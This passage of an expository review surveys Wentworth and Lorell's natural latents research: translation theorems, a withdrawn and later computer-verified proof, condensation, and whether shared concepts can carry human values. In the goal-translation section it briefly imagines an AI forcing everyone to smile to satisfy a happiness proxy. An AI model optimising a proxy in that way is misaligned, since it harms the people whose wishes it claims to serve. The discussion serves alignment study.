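The proof also shows that Bob's latent can be X₁ itself, such as a raw recording of every molecule in one chunk of gas. The temperature is a function of that recording, but Bob may never have worked it out or have a variable for it. The theorem therefore guarantees that a translation exists, which is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis's claim that different minds actually use the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell gave informal reasons to expect this convergence too. A system that can pass only a little information between its parts is under pressure to use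 the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input is under pressure to track what is redundant. They did not prove that either pressure is strong enough to produce convergence.

Natural latents answer the objection about infinite limits, because the theorems apply to finite systems and come with error bounds. Having only finitely many windows is therefore no longer a problem in principle. But Wentworth and Lorell used coins, dice and gases as their examples, and did not calculate the errors for a concept like "window".

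The objection about variables still stands, because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the system into the same variables. If the two particles' positions are independent once we know which side they are on, the side is a natural latent over the positions, but not over the centre of mass and the distance. Encoding also remains a problem, since Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's that nobody could compute in practice. The paper cites evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. This supports convergence in general, but it doesn't show that the shared representations satisfy mediation and redundancy.

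### A theorem withdrawn and proved again

Redundancy as defined above is strict, because each part alone must reveal the latent's exact value. The coin's bias fails this test because no finite number of flips can determine it exactly. A weaker condition requires only that an observer who has seen one part would learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that satisfy mediation and this weaker condition stochastic natural latents. They introduced deterministic natural latents, which satisfy the strict condition instead, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024).

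A reader's example shows the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose bumps below about the same temperature. Someone who sees the fog learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, while whether it is cold enough for fog is a deterministic one, because either sign is enough to tell.

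Many latents in a realistic world model are like the temperature in this example, so the 2025 translation theorem would be much less useful if deterministic latents were rare. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of similar size. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) offered a reward for a proof. That August they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They showed that the deterministic latent's errors need be no more than about nine times the stochastic latent's.

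The proof began by replacing the original latent with a resampled copy, drawn from the probabilities that X₁ alone implies. A supporting result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was meant to show that this step adds only a little error. After about 20 hours on the argument, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that it was wrong. Their *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how they and Lorell then found cases in which the added error has no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell marked their theorem as invalid. In October 2025 Lorell showed that the resampling step does work under a different measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but this did not fix the original theorem.

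Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. They searched by computer through distributions over pairs of variables with two or three values each, and the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

They were right that it was true. In *Redux*, Lorell (2026) announced a proof he had produced with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Readers then used AI models to lower the factor to 698 and later to 96, and to extend the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. They also showed that the best possible factor is at least 1.948, slightly higher than the computer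 searches had suggested.

The size of the factor matters in practice. A constant latent is trivially deterministic, and its only error is the information that the two parts share, which is about 3.9 bits for Carol's two batches. The coin's bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, because each batch adds roughly half a bit to what the other reveals about the bias. A factor of 96 therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits, which is useless when the constant already achieves 3.9. A factor of 2 would guarantee one with an error of at most about 2 bits, which is better than the constant.

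The 2025 translation theorem does not depend on the withdrawn proof, because it assumes strict redundancy. The new result is a reason to think that this assumption rules out fewer cases than it seems to, at least when the stochastic errors are very small.

### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat developed condensation, a different formal theory of shared concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) presented it to a wider audience and contrasted it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with how many bits it takes to encode everything. Condensation organises information so that people can look up only what they need. Its latents are like books in a library, with a catalogue that lists which books are relevant to each question.

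For the two eight-bit strings, a good library has three books, one for the four shared bits and one for the rest of each string. A reader who wants one string takes out two books containing eight bits, and a reader who wants both takes out all three, containing twelve. If the library kept each string in its own book, a reader who wants both would take out sixteen bits, four of them duplicates.

Eisenstat proved what *Research Directions in Condensation* calls the objectivity theorem. The main idea, as Kirchner (2026) summarises it in *Elementary Condensation*, is that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. The theory deals with whole collections of concepts, and Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain how its measures can help researchers choose between rival models of the same data.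 But Demski points out in *Condensation and Relevance* that condensation, like natural latents, starts from agreement on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Agents who began with different variables could still end up with different concepts.

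## 2024 to 2026: whether the results reach values, and where the program stands

The natural latent theorems give conditions under which one mind can translate another's concepts. Utility does not appear in them, so applying them to goals requires further inferences that are not part of the theorems.

### Translating a goal

Suppose a person's utility is u(Λ), where Λ is an exact natural latent over two parts of the world. An AI makes the same predictions about those parts but explains them with its own latent, Λ′. By the translation theorem, there is a function f such that Λ = f(Λ′). The AI can then rate every outcome as the person would by computing u(f(Λ′)), without having a concept like hers. For example, a machine that tracks each molecule in a room can act on someone's wish for a warm room if somebody gives it f.

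De Blanc's translated utility function has the same form. He had to search for his map between models, and Kosoy assumed that hers existed. The theorem adds conditions under which a map must exist, but it doesn't show how to find the map or how to make an AI care about the result.

Errors in the latents cause errors in the utilities. Suppose a gambler cares only whether heads or tails came up more often in Carol's first batch of flips, and an AI knows only the coin's bias. At most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain. A standard inequality in information theory limits the chance of a wrong best guess to half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so the AI will be wrong at most 6% of the time. A wrong guess changes the utility by at most the gap between the best and worst values of u, so the average error is at most 6% of that gap. For this coin, the AI would be wrong about 1.3% of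 the time. But if the worst outcome is everyone's death, even a small percentage of the gap is a very large error.

These figures are averages over the situations the model describes, and an AI's actions can change which situations arise. In the crowd example, 30 glimpses of a person are enough to tell almost for certain whether she is happy. If the AI forces everyone to smile, nobody can tell from the glimpses whether she is happy, so happiness is no longer a natural latent over them and the theorem no longer applies. To rely on the translation, designers would need happiness to remain a natural latent, and f to remain correct, under every action the AI might take.

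The redundancy condition gives different answers for the hard cases of 2020. If someone believes in ghosts that leave no traces, she can't infer their mood from any part of the world, and redundancy fails completely. But suppose she believes that contented ghosts cause both quiet nights and sound sleep. An AI may agree that the two go together but attribute both to shut windows, which keep out draughts. Since she and the AI make the same predictions, a translation can exist from "the ghosts are content" to "the windows are shut". Wentworth had expected a matching method to report an error for ghosts, but in this case it would report a match, and the AI would shut the windows to keep the ghosts content.

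The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai is an easier case. Redundancy requires that parts of the world reveal it, and her face, her messages and her friends' memories all do. The person who values her happiness doesn't have to see any of them. A moment of pleasure that leaves no trace in anyone's memory would not meet this requirement, though many people would say it matters.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

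Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, wrote that if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false, an AI's concepts might be so foreign that "human" or "do what I mean" could not be workably translated into them. Such an AI, if it wanted to keep humans around, would keep whatever matched its own concept of a human. Wentworth took this to be roughly the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave it a 10–20% chance of being right.

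Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected human and AI concepts to differ more when they were about actions, and to differ most for what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the mind using them works. An AI for which nothing takes effort might have no concept of "easy to understand". He considered human values heavily reflective.

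In a reply a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do. He thought the concept might still be natural for predicting people, even for a nonhuman mind, though he wasn't confident of this. Another commenter applied the same reasoning to values, arguing that humans behave enough like agents that anyone who wants to predict them efficiently will represent what they are trying to achieve. But the commenter saw no reason for an AI's own values to relate to this representation in a way we would like. So the reply to Yudkowsky makes it more plausible that an AI will have a concept of human values, but leaves open what the AI will want.

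A reader of Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the latest of his yearly posts on research strategy, raised the further difficulty that concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans but much less so for AIs. Even an AI that had these concepts might not extend them to new situations as people would, because the way people revise their values also depends on how their minds work. An AI could infer a person's present sense of humour from any large sample of her laughs, but there is no such record of what she would come to value after decades of reflection. The reader thought designers would have to use an indirect description, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, and doubted that this would be a simple concept for an AI.

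### Concepts that depend on senses, goals and data

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a grid of 36 pixels, in which an agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it between black and white. One agent scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Another scores a point for each white pixel around the rim and each black pixel in the middle. If both must keep their programs short, the author expects the first to develop the concept "top half" and the second "middle square", even though they perceive the same world in the same way. An agent's concepts also depend on its senses, so one with a black-and-white camera would have no concept of blue.

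Wentworth replied that people cannot see infrared or radio waves either, but formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. He expected agents with different senses to need greater capabilities before they converge. He did not think they needed similar goals, and said that if capable agents with different goals failed to converge, that would be strong evidence against his hypothesis. A narrow agent, such as one that only plays the pixel game, may use only a few of the available natural abstractions.

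This is a reasonable defence of shared concepts, but it weakens the case for shared goal inputs. The post's author asked whether an agent that values particular atoms being in exact positions would still reason with natural abstractions, because they are the practical way to get things done. Wentworth said it would. He therefore accepts that an agent can think in natural abstractions while its goal is about something else.

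The pixel game is a small counterexample to any claim that selection always produces goals about natural abstractions. The pixels start at random, so no region of the grid contains information about another, and the only natural latent over two regions is a constant. Training would still favour agents that pursue black top halves or white rims, because the designer chose to reward them. Wentworth conjectured only a tendency under fairly broad conditions, so the game doesn't refute his conjecture, but a theorem would have to exclude cases like it.

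*Abstractions are not Natural* also suggests that such a theorem might show that no agent can do better than chance at a goal unless the goal can be put in terms of natural abstractions. A box of gas fits this well, because an agent can heat the gas but cannot arrange for one chosen molecule to be in the left half of the box at noon tomorrow. The pixel game doesn't fit, because the agent controls every pixel directly, so the theorem would probably have to cover only goals about things that an agent influences from a distance. It would also leave out any part of a goal that never affects behaviour, such as concern for a stranger whom one cannot help, since selection cannot favour or remove it.

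Evidence from existing AI systems is hard to interpret. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) cites findings that as tasks become more general, the internal representations of different networks become more like each other, and more like activity in the parts of the brain that handle vision, hearing, movement and language. But many of these networks learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so they may share concepts because they share a source. Simple features such as edge detectors are useful for almost any image, so finding them everywhere is weak evidence that networks will share the concept "dog", and even weaker evidence that they will share "kindness". Training on human data may well be enough to give an AI human concepts. If so, the agreement depends on the training data, which developers can change, and would not extend to every capable mind.

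### Monogamy, honesty and chairs

Few of the worked examples involve anything that people value for its own sake. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs, teacups, biased coins and trees, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes testing each new piece of the theory on a fixed list of concepts, ranging from oranges and a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness.

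Monogamy shows why this could be difficult. Whether a couple is monogamous might be a latent over what each partner does and what their friends notice. For most couples these would agree. But the betrayed partner and the friends have no evidence of a secret affair, so redundancy fails in the cases people care most about.

Readers suggested other awkward concepts. One proposed honesty, and asked whether a person who sets out poisoned ant bait is being dishonest to the ants. Most people would say no, because they don't regard ants as partners in communication. If honesty applies only between agents of similar standing, a superintelligent AI might see no reason to apply it to humans. Another reader pointed out that calling an act dishonest expresses disapproval, so part of the concept is a value judgment. A third mentioned chairs, which vary greatly in shape and are alike mainly in that one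 person can sit on them. An AI would need to know about human bodies to see why stools and recliners belong together.

There may also be too many natural latents. Robert Adragna, a fellow at the agent theory research group Dovetail, noted that any subset of a collection of dogs has its own shared information. Ten dogs form more than a thousand subsets. Even if "dog" qualifies as a natural latent, the theory would still have to explain why a mind learns that latent and ignores most of the others.

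### Learning one's own values from reward

So far u has been a fixed function, and only its inputs have been in doubt. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, dropped this assumption. People say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it", which suggests that they have beliefs about their values and can be mistaken. Wentworth and Lorell proposed that the evidence for these beliefs is reward, meaning the brain's signals of pleasure, disgust and so on.

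Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then she learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. When someone tells her they are healthy, she raises it again without any new reward, because she already believes that health is valuable. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at putting any insect in her mouth. This explains her disgust without reference to her values, so she partly discounts it.

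In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell asked what these beliefs are about. They answered that a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of valuations compactly summarizes her reward signals. On their view, the values don't represent anything elsewhere in the world, just as the Harry Potter books don't describe an actual boy. Readers can still learn about Harry and make correct predictions about the next film. They noted that this account depends on an empirical claim, because reward signals might have no such summary.

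The valuation u is fictional, but its inputs, such as health and ant larvae, can be real. The account also suggests an argument for Wentworth's conjecture about goals. If people form beliefs about their values in the same way as their other beliefs, their values will be about variables already in their world models. If those variables are natural abstractions, the inputs to their goals will be too. But the account describes humans, and nobody has shown that evolution or training generally produces agents of this kind. The same reward signals also fit the rival hypothesis that the person values reward itself.

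Commenters questioned whether choosing the most compact description of an agent's rewards can settle what it values. Rats dislike very salty water until they are short of salt, when they find it rewarding. This could mean that the rat's valuation of salt changed, or that it always valued a stable balance in its body. The reply was that the better description is whichever summarises the rewards more compactly. In the harder case of drugs, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares the rush to a fault that turns half a television screen blue, which a viewer blames on the set and not the programme. One commenter objected that some users sincerely say the drug is what they want. Whether a person treats the rush as interference may depend on which desires she already accepts as her own.

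### What selection theorems establish

Researchers have had more success with theorems about world models. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that sufficiently competent agents must have learned what their actions cause, and the 2025 theorem on general agents extended this line of work. According to Nayebi, both results apply to agents that fully observe their environment, never choose at random, and have limited regret (the share of achievable success that an agent misses) even in the worst case.

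Nayebi presents his work as part of Wentworth's program. His proof requires only that the agent have low average regret, and it allows the agent to choose randomly. The proof gives the agent goals that contain a bet. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must first commit to "at most k openings in ten presses" or "more than k", and then press the lever ten times. An agent that bets well will choose "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upwards. Nayebi's formula uses this switching point to estimate the probability as 0.65. With 100 presses, the estimate is 0.695.

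An agent that makes these bets well must therefore contain, in some form, the probability that the action leads to the result. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, fixed probabilities, and a path from any state to any other. It recovers what would happen if the agent took an action, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment. Suppose an event has an 80% chance after one history of observations and a 20% chance after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way, and its average regret will be 37.5%. An agent with low regret therefore needs a memory that distinguishes the two histories. This is close to a proof that selection produces latent variables, since the agent must keep track of something its current observation doesn't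 reveal.

One corollary comes close to Wentworth's conjecture about shared concepts. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of bets, and both remember only the distinctions the bets require, their memories must be the same except for their labels. But the corollary assumes that memory is this minimal and does not derive it from selection. It also applies only to agents that face the same bets. Nayebi notes that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test, and the pixel game illustrates the same point.

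None of these theorems constrains what an agent's goals are about. In each proof, the experimenter supplies the goals, and a competent agent is one that can pursue whichever goal it receives. The closest result is another of Nayebi's corollaries, which shows that if the right answer to the same bet depends on a hidden condition, such as which of two regimes is in force, a competent agent must keep track of that condition. Nayebi compares such variables to moods or bodily drives, which influence behaviour across many tasks. These variables help the agent do well by a standard that someone else has set, so they don't determine what it would pursue if left to itself.

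### Where the program stands

Wentworth's overall plan has changed little since 2023. Researchers would first understand abstraction and agency well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then choose a concept that makes a good target and point the AI's planning machinery at it, a step he calls retargeting the search. The plan would not rely on selection to produce the right goal, but it requires an AI whose planning machinery can be separated from what it values.

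A commenter on the 2025 plan doubted that minds are built this way. If a person were edited to spend 50 years on a desert island working on one problem in number theory, the commenter argued, she would sooner or later ask why she was doing it. Removing her ability to ask would probably also damage the open-ended curiosity she needs to solve the problem. Another commenter replied that people can readily plan for goals they don't have, and that these plans are not much worse than their usual ones. That suggests the planning machinery is fairly general, at least over short periods. The first commenter accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for a lifetime.

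Attempts to apply the theory have produced little so far. In late 2023 and early 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image-generating network. The editor did not work well, and they came to regard the project as a mistake because they learned so little from it. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced no notable results.

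In 2025 they continued to publish on natural latents but focused mainly on finding the next major result, a search Wentworth described as "wide open, very exploratory". They are approaching it from two directions. The first is to start with physical systems and ask which summaries describe them well, as energy, volume and number of particles do for a gas. Natural latents came out of this approach. They indicate which information a summary must contain, but not how to represent it or what laws connect one summary to another. In the second, Wentworth asks why so many technical descriptions, from circuit diagrams to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines. One commenter suggested that people don't draw diagrams of systems too complicated for them to follow, in which case the pattern reflects human limits more than the structure of the world.

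The other direction starts with trained networks. Researchers would look for general rules about how patterns in the data become part of a network, then use those rules to discover what natural abstractions are. Wentworth considers this side less developed and expects it to need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions a learning system favours. A commenter objected that the standard version of that theory describes a learner that compares all possible solutions, whereas evolution and ordinary training move by small steps. Training will practically never find a solution with 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, but it may find the whole if each group of 50 parts helps a little. Any theorem about what selection produces would have to account for this difference.

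Some critics think the program is trying to generalise too soon. One compared it to leaping from a few examples to the highest principles, a habit Francis Bacon criticised. Another likened asking for a formula for good concepts to asking for a formula for a strong economy, since many separate ideas go into both. The 2025 plan describes natural latents as a major foothold, with more work still to do.

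These two people still do the program's core work, though others have contributed proofs, criticisms and rival theories. In 2024 they estimated that they would need to be three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. Lorell's computer-checked proof settled one of the main open questions about natural latents in 2026. The next problems listed in the 2025 plan concern how to represent abstractions, what laws govern them and how networks store them, but not what selected agents' goals are about.
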